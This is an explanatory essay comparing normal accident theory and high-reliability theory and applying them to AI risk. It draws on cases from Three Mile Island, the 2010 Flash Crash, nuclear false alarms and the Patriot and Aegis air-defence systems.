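# Are AI catastrophes unavoidable "normal accidents", or can high-reliability organizations prevent them?

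## The dispute over accidents in complex technology

Normal accident theory and high-reliability theory are rival accounts, both from the sociology of organizations, of why hazardous technologies fail and how much good management can do about it. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979. He argued that the design of some technologies makes serious accidents impossible to rule out, however careful their operators are. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, responded with studies of high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Engineers in the field of system safety later rejected parts of both theories. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and management,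 that engineers have to design in and control. The dispute developed around reactors, aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, and powerful artificial intelligence (AI) has given researchers a reason to revive it.

### Three Mile Island and the normal accident

The accident at Three Mile Island began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when the pumps that fed water to Unit 2's steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure rose in the pipes around the reactor core, and a relief valve opened to release it, then stuck open. Cooling water escaped through the valve as steam, while the control room instruments indicated that the valve had closed. No gauge showed how much water covered the core, because in normal operation the vessel was always full. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the pressure in the system,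 and that level was high. To keep the pressurizer from filling completely, they cut back the emergency cooling water, and the core overheated. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which gives this sequence in its *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, reports no detectable health effects. It estimates that the two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

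A government commission asked Perrow to help with its inquiry, although, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A career that's no accident*, he had paid no attention to industrial accidents until then. Babcock and Wilcox, which built the reactor, blamed the operators. Perrow blamed the system in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981). After an earlier failure of the same valve, the plant had added a cheap indicator that showed whether a signal had been sent to close the valve, not whether it had closed. Operators at Davis-Besse, a similar plant in Ohio, had cut back the water in the same way when their own valve stuck in 1977. Their reactor's core was not damaged because it was running at about nine percent of capacity. In a later encyclopedia article, *Accidents, Normal* (2001), Perrow counted four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed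 safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any one of them alone.

Perrow used the term "normal accident", or "system accident", for an accident in which several small failures interact in a way nobody foresaw. He called these accidents normal because he saw them as inherent in the system, though he thought they were rare. Two properties make a system prone to them, interactive complexity and tight coupling. A system is interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in ways that are unplanned and hard to see or understand at the time. For example, if a chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage of its process to warm another, a fault in one stage can surface in the other. Tight coupling means there is so little slack between parts that a disturbance in one reaches others before anyone can step in. The steam generators at Three Mile Island could boil dry in two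 or three minutes, while those designed by other firms would take fifteen or thirty.

Perrow crossed the two properties to make a grid and placed whole industries in it:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Normal accidents happen only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Perrow put nuclear plants, aircraft, chemical plants, space missions and military early-warning systems in this category. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so when part of it fails, engineers can see what has happened but cannot isolate the damage. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its parts interact in unexpected ways, but it can replace an absent dean or reverse a bad decision. An assembly line is neither complex nor tightly coupled, so a breakdown halfway along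 has no surprising effects further down, and there is time to fix it.

Perrow also saw no clear solution to the problem of who should control these systems. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast and only the top of the organization has a view of the whole. But complexity requires local control, because only the operators on the spot can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Trying harder would not resolve this conflict. Perrow concluded that society should abandon such a system, scale it back sharply, or redesign it to be more linear and more loosely coupled if it could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas of land.

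*Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (Hopkins, 2001) questions Perrow's central example, and Perrow's own 1981 article contains evidence that supports the doubt. A report by an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, which reached the NRC in November 1977 and Babcock and Wilcox the following April, had described how such an accident could unfold. After the scare at Davis-Besse, an engineer at Babcock and Wilcox urged the company to warn every plant that used the same equipment. His memo went out nineteen months later, after the accident. Perrow argues that a warning stands out from the noise only in hindsight. US plants were filing some 2,000 event reports a year, and the new instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months. This argument explains the confusion in the control room well, but it does less to show that nobody could have prevented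 the accident, because at least two engineers had seen the danger.

Perrow also applied his theory more narrowly than many of his readers do. In *Accidents, Normal* he judged that the Challenger space shuttle, the Bhopal chemical leak, Chernobyl and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because people had made large, avoidable mistakes in each case. His forecasting record is mixed. In 1981 he expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants within five years. The NRC still ranks Three Mile Island as the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, but Perrow's figure included near accidents, so his forecast was not clearly wrong.

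### The trouble with redundancy

Engineers usually guard against failure with redundancy, which means adding backup parts or checks meant to work when the first ones fail. In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that extra safeguards add complexity and so can create new kinds of accident.

At Fermi 1, a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan, a device meant to limit the consequences of a meltdown caused a partial one in October 1966. Late in the reactor's design, someone worried that molten fuel might collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. The designers added six metal flow guides to spread the fuel out, and covered them with thin zirconium liners to protect them from the heat. Two of the liners came loose, and the flowing sodium carried them up against the core, where they blocked the coolant and two fuel elements partly melted. Lochbaum (2016), in *Nuclear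 Plant Accidents*, reports that workers had noticed abnormally high temperatures in June and August but suspected faulty sensors, and that workers removed the guides before the restart because the guides had no useful safety function. The NRC's *Fermi* history puts that restart three years and nine months after the accident.

The liners were an added safeguard, not a duplicate of anything. Duplicates have a weakness of their own, which engineers call common-mode failure: one cause disables several supposedly independent parts or safeguards at once. Some invented numbers illustrate how much this matters. Suppose two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands, for unrelated reasons. The chance that both fail on the same demand is

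1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Now add a single cause, such as a fire or a shared design error, that knocks out both safeguards once in 10,000 demands. The chance of losing both becomes

0.0001 + (0.9999 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.000101,

or about 1 in 9,900. The pair is roughly a hundred times less dependable than the first calculation promised. Buying a third safeguard of the same kind barely helps. If the shared cause disables that one too, the figure improves only to about 1 in 10,000, although on paper three independent safeguards would fail together once in a billion.

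People who believe the figure on paper may also take risks they would otherwise avoid. The space shuttle Challenger broke up after a cold-weather launch in 1986. The joints of its booster rockets had a primary and a backup rubber seal, or O-ring. As Leveson, Dulac and colleagues describe in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), the failure of the primary seal caused the backup to fail. Before the launch, having a backup had helped persuade the decision makers that the shuttle would survive even if the primary seal failed.

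### The high-reliability reply

The Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Perrow's reasoning suggested that accidents were likely in these places, but very few occurred. Related studies covered power grid operators and firefighting teams. The organizational theorist Karl Weick became the best-known writer on what these groups had in common.

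Under a criterion Roberts proposed in 1990, an organization is highly reliable if it could have failed with catastrophic consequences tens of thousands of times but did not. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) quotes the criterion in full.

On the carriers, the researchers found much deliberate duplication. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear (the cables that stop a landing aircraft), and a senior officer oversaw them. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the school's general prescriptions, which include leaders who put a high priority on safety, constant training, and study of past accidents and near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not). They also include a strong safety culture, the shared habits and expectations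 that determine how an organization treats hazards, warnings and dissent.

In 1999 Weick and two colleagues, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, reduced the case studies to five traits, which have since become the standard summary:

- Preoccupation with failure. People report small errors promptly and treat them as symptoms of a fault in the system.
- Reluctance to simplify. They distrust the easy explanation and want colleagues with different experience to look at the same problem.
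- Sensitivity to operations. They keep watching what is actually going on, including whether the safety barriers still work.
- Commitment to resilience. They assume errors will happen and practise catching and containing them.
- Flexible decision structures. Hierarchy governs routine work, but in an emergency authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. Later writers call this deference to expertise.

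Flexible decision structures directly answer Perrow's problem of command. He thought it difficult, and perhaps impossible, for a system to be centralized and decentralized at once. The high-reliability researchers thought they had seen organizations switch between the two as needed.

### Sagan's test on nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined accidents and near misses in the US nuclear arsenal to see whether normal accident theory or high-reliability theory explained them better. The arsenal seemed to favor high-reliability theory, because it had military discipline and elaborate backups, and there had never been an accidental nuclear detonation.

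In one incident, on 28 October 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar station in Moorestown, New Jersey, falsely reported that a nuclear missile launched from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. According to Aspects of History's *Nuclear Near Misses*, the station was running a test tape just as a satellite came over the horizon in the direction of Cuba. Officers realized the mistake only after the expected explosion failed to occur. Although no harm resulted, the incident is otherwise very close to Perrow's definition. Two harmless events combined to create a situation that the people on duty could not interpret in the minutes they had. During the same crisis, the Air Force went ahead with a previously approved test flight of an Atlas missile over the Pacific. Arms Control Wonk (2010) calls it fortunate that Moscow had no early-warning satellite in orbit to see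 it.

In January 1968, a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Rubber cushions blocking a heating vent had caught fire, according to *Command and control*, an article in the magazine of the hi-fi maker PS Audio. The aircraft lost power, the crew bailed out, and the plane hit the ice seven miles from the base. Conventional explosive in the bombs went off and scattered radioactive material, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan discussed the crash in a chapter on redundancy because the bomber was itself a backup. It circled above Thule to watch the missile-warning radar there, so that if the radar's signal stopped, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. If the burning aircraft had hit the radar, commanders in the United States would have lost the warning station and its backup together, which is also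 what they would have expected to see in a Soviet first strike.

In later work Sagan described two more ways in which redundancy backfires. People skip a check when they assume a colleague will do it, and managers use the extra margin to run the system harder. He judged that backups, discipline and learning by trial and error had not made the arsenal safe. Learning in particular had suffered because the organizations misunderstood some incidents and covered up others. Perrow welcomed the book and thought it added a point his own theory had underplayed, which is that the parts of a large organization have their own interests and often put them ahead of safety.

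The high-reliability side can accept every one of Sagan's incidents and still disagree with him. Leveson and colleagues observe that the incidents could equally show that the United States was lucky or that its defences worked, so near misses alone cannot settle the dispute. Rochlin claimed only that high-reliability organizations constantly seek reliability and manage risky technology effectively, not that their record is perfect. Roberts's criterion makes near misses even harder to interpret, because it counts catastrophes that could have happened but did not, and each new near miss Sagan found therefore makes the arsenal rate as more reliable. Perrow had some evidence for luck from another industry. After the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal, which killed thousands of people, the US government counted seventeen releases in the United States over twenty years that had the same catastrophic potential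 but happened without the other conditions for a disaster, such as the wind direction or a population close by.

### The system-safety critique

Leveson and colleagues, three engineers and an organizational scholar, think the two camps have been talking past each other because neither defined its terms. They accept that complexity and tight coupling raise risk, but object that Perrow assigned these properties to whole industries, when engineers choose them for each design. Nuclear power plants can differ in how tightly coupled they are, and spacecraft, which Perrow classed as tightly coupled, often have conservative, loosely coupled designs. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred some classifications from how often accidents occurred, which would make his argument circular.

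They also test the grid against accident rates, but this part of their case is weaker. Commercial aircraft are in the most dangerous cell and have very few accidents, while refineries and chemical plants, which they count as manufacturing, have many. But Perrow put chemical plants in the same cell as nuclear plants, and he never claimed that normal accidents were frequent.

Perrow reasoned that safety measures add complexity and therefore accidents. The better argument against him is that this is true of redundancy, which Leveson and colleagues rank among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a system safe, but not of removing a hazard, decoupling parts or simplifying the design. Replacing a toxic material with a harmless one removes the hazard altogether, and plugs that fit only the right socket prevent wiring errors without adding anything for an operator to misread. Designers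 also do not have to foresee every chain of events. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a ship can carry lifeboats without a complete list of the ways it might sink.

Nuclear weapons also provide an example that counts against Sagan's pessimism. *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* credits the absence of accidental detonations to simple mechanical devices and three principles. Isolation keeps stray electricity away from the detonators. Incompatibility means that an accident is very unlikely to produce the arming signal. Inoperability means that a vital part stops working early in a fire or crash.

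The case for high-reliability organizations is no stronger. Air traffic control, one of its main examples, is safe because its designers decoupled it by dividing the sky into sectors, limiting the handovers between them, and keeping aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert a landing. La Porte and a co-author had written that such organizations work with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations" and with stable processes. Leveson and colleagues reply that anyone with nearly full knowledge can make a system safe by standard methods, and that the hard cases are those where the knowledge does not exist. However, their list of the systems studied omits the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, the one case that cannot easily count as simple or loosely coupled.

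Copying the practices of successful organizations is also risky because those practices may depend on conditions that other organizations lack. A sailor who aborts a landing on an aircraft carrier can only move the system towards a safe state, so he does not need to know what is happening elsewhere. A pilot who breaks off a landing at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft taking off. Air traffic controllers also have safety as their mission, whereas most organizations have other goals, which can conflict with safety. Before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station. Leveson and colleagues found only one complete success in putting safety first, a US Navy programme called SUBSAFE that protects submarines against flooding. No submarine in the programme had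 been lost to hull failure in 45 years, but the programme has one narrow aim and no competitors.

They base these objections on a distinction they think both schools missed, between reliability and safety. Reliability is the probability that a part does what its specification requires, while safety is the whole system's freedom from unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander, a NASA probe, crashed with every part in working order. Its legs produced a spurious signal as they unfolded during the descent, which was expected. The software treated the signal as a touchdown, as its specification required, and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. A backup copy of the software would not have prevented the crash, because it would have followed the same specification.

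Leveson and Perrow therefore disagree less than the tone of the critique suggests. Redesign was one of the options Perrow offered, and both hold that complex, tightly coupled designs persist because they are efficient. They differ mainly on how often an organization will choose the safer design when that means giving something up. Leveson and colleagues report that the sacrifice can be smaller than managers think. In their model of NASA's plans to return people to the Moon, pushing for faster development shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent, because rushed work had to be redone, and it severely harmed the safety of the design. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. This surprised the managers, though Leveson and colleagues suspect it would not have surprised safety engineers.

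## How complexity, speed and competition could make AI accidents unavoidable

Maas (2018), a legal scholar then at the University of Copenhagen, applied Perrow's theory to AI in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*. Maas concluded that many AI systems may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation, because of how the systems work and how the organizations that use them behave.

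### Maas's argument

He begins with opacity. Engineers cannot fully trace how a machine-learning system arrives at its outputs, or test it in every situation it will face. When it fails, they may not know whether a sensor broke, the training data were skewed or someone fed it a hostile input. Opacity also hides near misses. For some AI applications, it is unclear what a near miss would look like, so operators may get few warnings and may learn little from a clean record about how bad the eventual failure could be.

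Many AI systems act inside networks or markets faster than people can follow, so a human supervisor may step in too late. Like Perrow, Maas thinks that added safeguards can themselves cause accidents. He adds that automated safeguards encourage automation bias, which is excess trust in a machine's output.

Safety also competes with other goals. An engineer who reports a trivial-looking anomaly just before a release is an inconvenience, and companies may keep quiet about incidents to avoid revealing how their systems work. A more recent Deloitte survey of companies that already use AI supports this. Only one in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, which are AI systems that act on their own (cited in Jackson, 2026, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organization RAND).

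Competition makes these problems worse. Opponents feed each other misleading data and hack each other's systems, which makes the systems harder to predict. Each side also gains by reacting faster, and the fear of falling behind pushes them to deploy systems they have barely tested. Maas warns that the extreme result could be a "flash war", in which the two sides' automated systems escalate a conflict that neither side intended.

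He allows for two exceptions, neither of which applies on a battlefield. A biased algorithm that advises on prison sentences does harm, but people act on its advice slowly enough to check it for errors. In health care and transport, everyone involved wants safe operation, so even competitors have a reason to share lessons.

Maas proposes making AI systems less opaque or less tightly coupled, and limiting their speed and autonomy outside the environments they were built for. He also wants networks to combine different AI designs, and companies to share incident reports. He does not rely on the usual remedy of having a person approve what the machine does, because that person may simply end up taking the blame.

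These remedies are in tension with Maas's claim that regulators should treat normal accidents "not as a possibility, but as an inevitability". If looser coupling makes such accidents less likely, a loose enough system should hardly have them at all, as Perrow thought was true of universities. Maas adds in parentheses that nobody can design the risk out without giving up many of the technology's benefits. His "inevitability" is therefore partly a prediction that people will refuse to give up those benefits for safety. This prediction is plausible where rivalry is strong, but much less so in a hospital.

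In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023), Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy also apply Perrow's theory to AI. They expect different algorithms to interact directly as AI spreads, forming tightly coupled systems whose capacity for harm nobody can predict. They conclude that a normal accident is "only a matter of time". But almost any hazard will cause an accident given enough time. An accident with a 1 percent chance of happening each year has a 63 percent chance of happening at least once in a century (1 − 0.99^100), while one with a 0.01 percent yearly chance has about a 1 percent chance. A regulator would treat these two hazards very differently, and Perrow's theory does not provide the yearly chance.

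It does not specify how large the accident would be either. Jackson also tells readers to assume a future of "inevitable normal AI accidents", but he means incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars, all well below a national catastrophe. He worries that enough of them could cancel out much of AI's value.

### The Flash Crash

Maas compares his flash war to the flash crashes of financial markets, the most famous of which took place in the United States on 6 May 2010. The trading algorithms involved followed rules people had written and were not learned models, so the crash is evidence about speed and coupling but provides little evidence about the opacity of machine learning.

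The flash crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000. The timeline below draws on a joint report by staff of two regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes at length. Other details come from *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a speech by an SEC official (Berman, 2010).

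| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | Standing offers to buy are down to about 15,000 contracts, from about 100,000 that morning |
| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 are left, and the price has fallen 5.1 percent since 2:32. The exchange pauses trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then starts to recover |
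| 2:51 | The fund company finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds have gone through since 2:40 at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 level |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to where it was before the drop |

The fund company wanted to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its algorithm aimed to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly it filled the order. This rule is cautious in a quiet market, because the algorithm slows down when others trade less. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers, and they soon began to sell as well. Trading volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, which made the market look healthy even though offers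 to buy were running out. The algorithm sold faster because volume had risen.

Kirilenko and colleagues used records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, and found that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. These firms routinely take the last few contracts available at one price just before the price moves, then trade at the next one. In calm conditions this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds. On 6 May they did the same as prices fell, selling their own holdings to the last buyers at a price before slower traders could. Deliberate deception may also have played a part. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged a trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, in 2015 with fraud and market manipulation, including the use of spoofing algorithms, which place orders the trader intends to cancel.

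The five-second pause is the best evidence in this case against the view that such accidents are unavoidable. The published version of *The Flash Crash* explains that traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed none. The fund company had sold about 35,000 contracts by then, and it sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, while the price was recovering. So the size of the order cannot explain the crash on its own, and a little slack that the exchange had built in beforehand was enough to stop the fall in the E-mini.

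The pause did not protect individual shares, whose worst moments came after it. Trading firms' own automatic limits stopped them at different times and in different ways. Traders told SEC staff that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade on faulty data, and they did not want to trade even if the prices were real. Procter & Gamble's shares were down 23 percent, then 36 percent a minute later, and Berman was struck that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million to buy them at the smaller discount. It was prudent for each firm to withdraw, but their combined withdrawal left the market without buyers.

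### When the new safeguards interacted

US regulators responded by adding more trading pauses. Within weeks, exchanges began to halt trading in any large company whose shares moved 10 percent in five minutes. A finer system called "limit up-limit down" replaced this rule from 2013. Under this system, described in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events* (Moise and Flaherty, 2017), a share may trade only within a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. If quotes stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every exchange for five minutes, then reopens with an auction.

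On 24 August 2015, after a sell-off in Asia, the system triggered 1,278 halts. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, most of which are funds that trade like a single share but hold many. One reason, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, was that other safeguards had kept nearly half of the shares in these funds from opening on time on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders had to price the funds without knowing what those shares were worth, and the funds' prices plunged.

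*Traders, Start Your Engines*, by the US investment funds' trade association, the ICI, argued that the halts had worked but the restarts had not. Exchanges used different methods to set reopening prices, and some kept waiting orders while others returned them to brokers. The ICI had an interest in blaming the exchanges rather than its members' products, and the SEC's evidence did not fully fit this explanation. A fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 index also swung violently, although every Nasdaq share had opened on schedule. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* traced the halts in these funds to a surge in trading and a retreat by the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell. The safeguards did interact badly, much as Perrow would have predicted, but they were not the only cause.

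The SEC later considered abandoning halts in individual shares, according to Reuters' *SEC Considers New Trading Rules* (2016). The exchanges instead agreed on a common procedure for restarting trading, which the SEC approved in January 2017, according to NYSE's *ETF Fact Sheet Amendment 12*. Moise and Flaherty found that under the bands there were fewer halts in large companies' shares than under the 2010 rule, but more in smaller companies' shares. Cancelled trades, their proxy for obvious errors, did not fall overall.

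Maas recommends a variety of AI designs to protect networks from flash crashes. Variety does help when identical systems would all make the same mistake, but in 2010 and 2015 differences between safeguards were part of the trouble. Berman compared the firms' mismatched pauses to a stadium where half the crowd stands and half sits, so nobody can see properly. Everyone needs the same rules for stopping and restarting, even though trading strategies can usefully differ.

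It also shows how regulators can manage a tightly coupled system that they do not fully understand. Twice in seven years, they let it fail, studied the failure and changed the rules. They could do this because exchanges can cancel trades and open again the next morning. Some of the literature on learned models that interact in the same way still consists of scenarios. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine an electricity grid where AI trading agents copy one another and destabilize the energy market, or keep prices high without agreeing to.

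### Structural risk and the limits of one company's caution

Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), divide the risks of AI into accidents, misuse and structure. An accident happens when a system does something its makers did not intend, and misuse when someone deliberately uses a system to do harm. Structural risk comes from the incentives and competition around a technology, which can lead to harm without any malfunction or malicious user. They argue that people who think only about accidents and misuse tend to focus on the last step before the harm, and so on the machine or person closest to it.

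In the 2010 flash crash, the selling algorithm followed its rule, and the firms that stopped buying acted sensibly. An investigator looking for a broken part would have found little, because the danger came from how everyone's reasonable choices combined.

Structural risk limits what one careful organization can achieve. A company that tests its models thoroughly and listens to its engineers makes an accident with those models less likely, but this does not directly make its competitors' models safer. If the company slows down alone, customers and investors may move to a less careful one.

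On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic delayed it to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modeled the effect of the delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026). Their median estimate was that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 5 to 7 percent of six weeks.

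That estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive. The extra work on security and alignment may still make Anthropic's own accidents less likely, which is the kind of benefit high-reliability theorists would look for. If the forecasters are right, one leading company delaying its next large training run by a month and a half gives everyone else hardly any more time to prepare. The delay would matter more if other companies copied it.

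### Nuclear command and control

Maas's two exceptions offer little protection in nuclear command and control, the network of sensors, communications and people that a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of its own weapons. Nuclear-armed rivals share an interest in avoiding an accidental war, but each also fears losing its weapons in a surprise attack. They also can't count on slow decisions, because a land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one launched from a nearby submarine takes less. Maas points to the false alarms that Sagan and others documented as evidence that small faults could already spread quickly through this network.

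AI could influence a launch decision at two points without controlling the launch itself. In early warning, a model would judge whether a satellite or radar signal shows a missile. In decision support, it would combine reports from many sources into an assessment and a set of options for leaders. A person would still decide, but automation bias could make that decision close to automatic. Maas cites the US Patriot air-defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in the 2003 Iraq war. Its operators were nominally in control but could approve even the system's mistaken requests out of habit.

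The best-known Soviet false alarm had a better outcome because an officer did not trust his equipment. On 26 September 1983, a new satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov would have found it harder to doubt a system that had been right for ten years.

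The same incident also supports the case for AI. A model that compared satellite images with radar and weather data might have recognized the reflections, leaving Petrov with no decision to make. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn, who held workshops with nuclear and AI specialists for RAND, concluded in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that AI could make war less likely by giving leaders better information. Maas also leaves open the possibility that later AI systems could monitor others for signs of failure.

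The difficulty is that developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack to train a model on. They have to rely on simulations and ordinary missile launches, and the most dangerous false alarm may be one that nobody thought to simulate. Better accuracy can also change how people respond. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old system produces ten serious false alarms a year and its wary officers mistake one in 1,000 of them for an attack:

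10 × 1/1,000 = 0.01 mistakes a year.

A better system produces only one false alarm a year, but its officers trust it and believe one in 50:

1 × 1/50 = 0.02 mistakes a year.

The new system raises a tenth as many false alarms as the old one, but it is twice as dangerous because its officers believe a larger share of them. If they believed only one false alarm in 200, it would be half as dangerous as the old system. Engineers cannot tell which outcome will occur by testing the model alone, because that also depends on the people who use it and how much time they have.

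AI can also raise the risk from outside the command system. In *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons, computers and people* (2019), Shahar Avin and S. M. Amadae concentrate on peripheral systems that affect nuclear risk only indirectly. Geist and Lohn worried that AI might help one state find another's submarines and mobile missiles, and they thought an adversary's beliefs about this could matter as much as the technology's actual abilities. Even if nothing malfunctions on either side, a government that fears losing its weapons has a reason to launch sooner and to hand more of the warning process to machines, which makes this a structural risk.

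In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use them. The 2022 promise is broader because "informing" covers early warning and decision support, where automation bias would cause harm. Neither statement specifies how much time the person in control must have, or requires a separate source of information to check the machine against.

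## Which organizational practices could prevent AI accidents

Keeping a person in control helps only if the organization around that person works. For this reason, the computer scientist Dietterich applied high-reliability theory to AI in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018). He argued that in high-risk uses, people and AI must function as one high-reliability organization, because powerful technology magnifies human failures as well as design errors.

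### Dietterich's three lessons

His first lesson is to build the five traits of high-reliability organizations into the AI itself. A system would monitor its own behavior, its operators and its surroundings for anomalies and near misses. It would combine several different models so that one model's error could not decide the outcome, and it would pass hard cases to the person best able to handle them. Combining models is a form of redundancy, so it is vulnerable to common-mode failure, since models trained on similar data may make the same mistake.

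The second lesson is to keep AI out of places where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. South Wales Police used face recognition at 15 public events to look for people with outstanding arrest warrants. They caught 234 people and got 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3 percent of the alerts were false. The software could still have judged most faces correctly. If the cameras had scanned 500,000 people (an invented number), it would have wrongly flagged about one in 200. Most alerts were false because wanted people are rare in a crowd, and a system meant to miss none of them has to raise alerts on weak evidence.

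Dietterich thought a police force could cope with face recognition errors by having officers check every alert, look for patterns in the errors and keep the warrant list accurate. He contrasted this with a proposal to put face recognition in the body cameras of US police, where an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time to check an alert. Even with identical software, only the first organization has enough slack to catch the software's errors.

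Lastly, Dietterich wanted AI to monitor the people for complacency, overconfidence and reduced attention, and to have the power to halt operations. This works where stopping is safe, but shutting down an air-defence crew's equipment while a missile is approaching would leave the crew worse off than complacency would.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy run similar automated air-defence systems in very different ways, so comparing them is a good test of whether organization matters. Paul Scharre, a former soldier who works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made this comparison in his 2018 book *Army of None*.

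The Patriot shootdowns that Maas cited killed three friendly airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In late March a Patriot battery's computer wrongly identified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft also failed, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the computer's identification.

The Army then ordered its batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that commanders could double-check before anything fired. On 2 April, radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how the officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor struck a nearby US Navy F-18.

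The second accident fits Perrow's theory well, since the new safeguard interacted with an old setting in a way the officer did not expect. The first fits it badly, because its problems were already known. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) cites a Defense Department task force that was puzzled why nobody had fixed the friend-or-foe equipment, which had performed poorly in many exercises. Hawley, an Army psychologist, had warned about Patriot's automatic mode in a 1992 paper, but the Army later cut its crews' training. After the war, a member of the investigating team told Hawley that his paper had predicted everything that happened.

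The Navy's system, Aegis, can also fire without human approval, but the organization around it is different:

| | Patriot in 2003 | Aegis as Scharre observed it |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the firing rules | Designers, years in advance | The ship's officers and senior sailors, before each deployment |
| Who makes the decision | For the Tornado, a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training | The captain, who in Scharre's example had 18 years of experience |
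| Normal setting | Automatic | Manual, unless the captain expects a fight |
| Practice | Mostly rote drills | Daily use at sea, including tests of the rules with the weapons disabled |

When an Aegis crew showed Scharre the fully automatic mode, an officer kept a hand on a key that cuts off power to the weapons. He turned it to let the system fire once, then turned it back.

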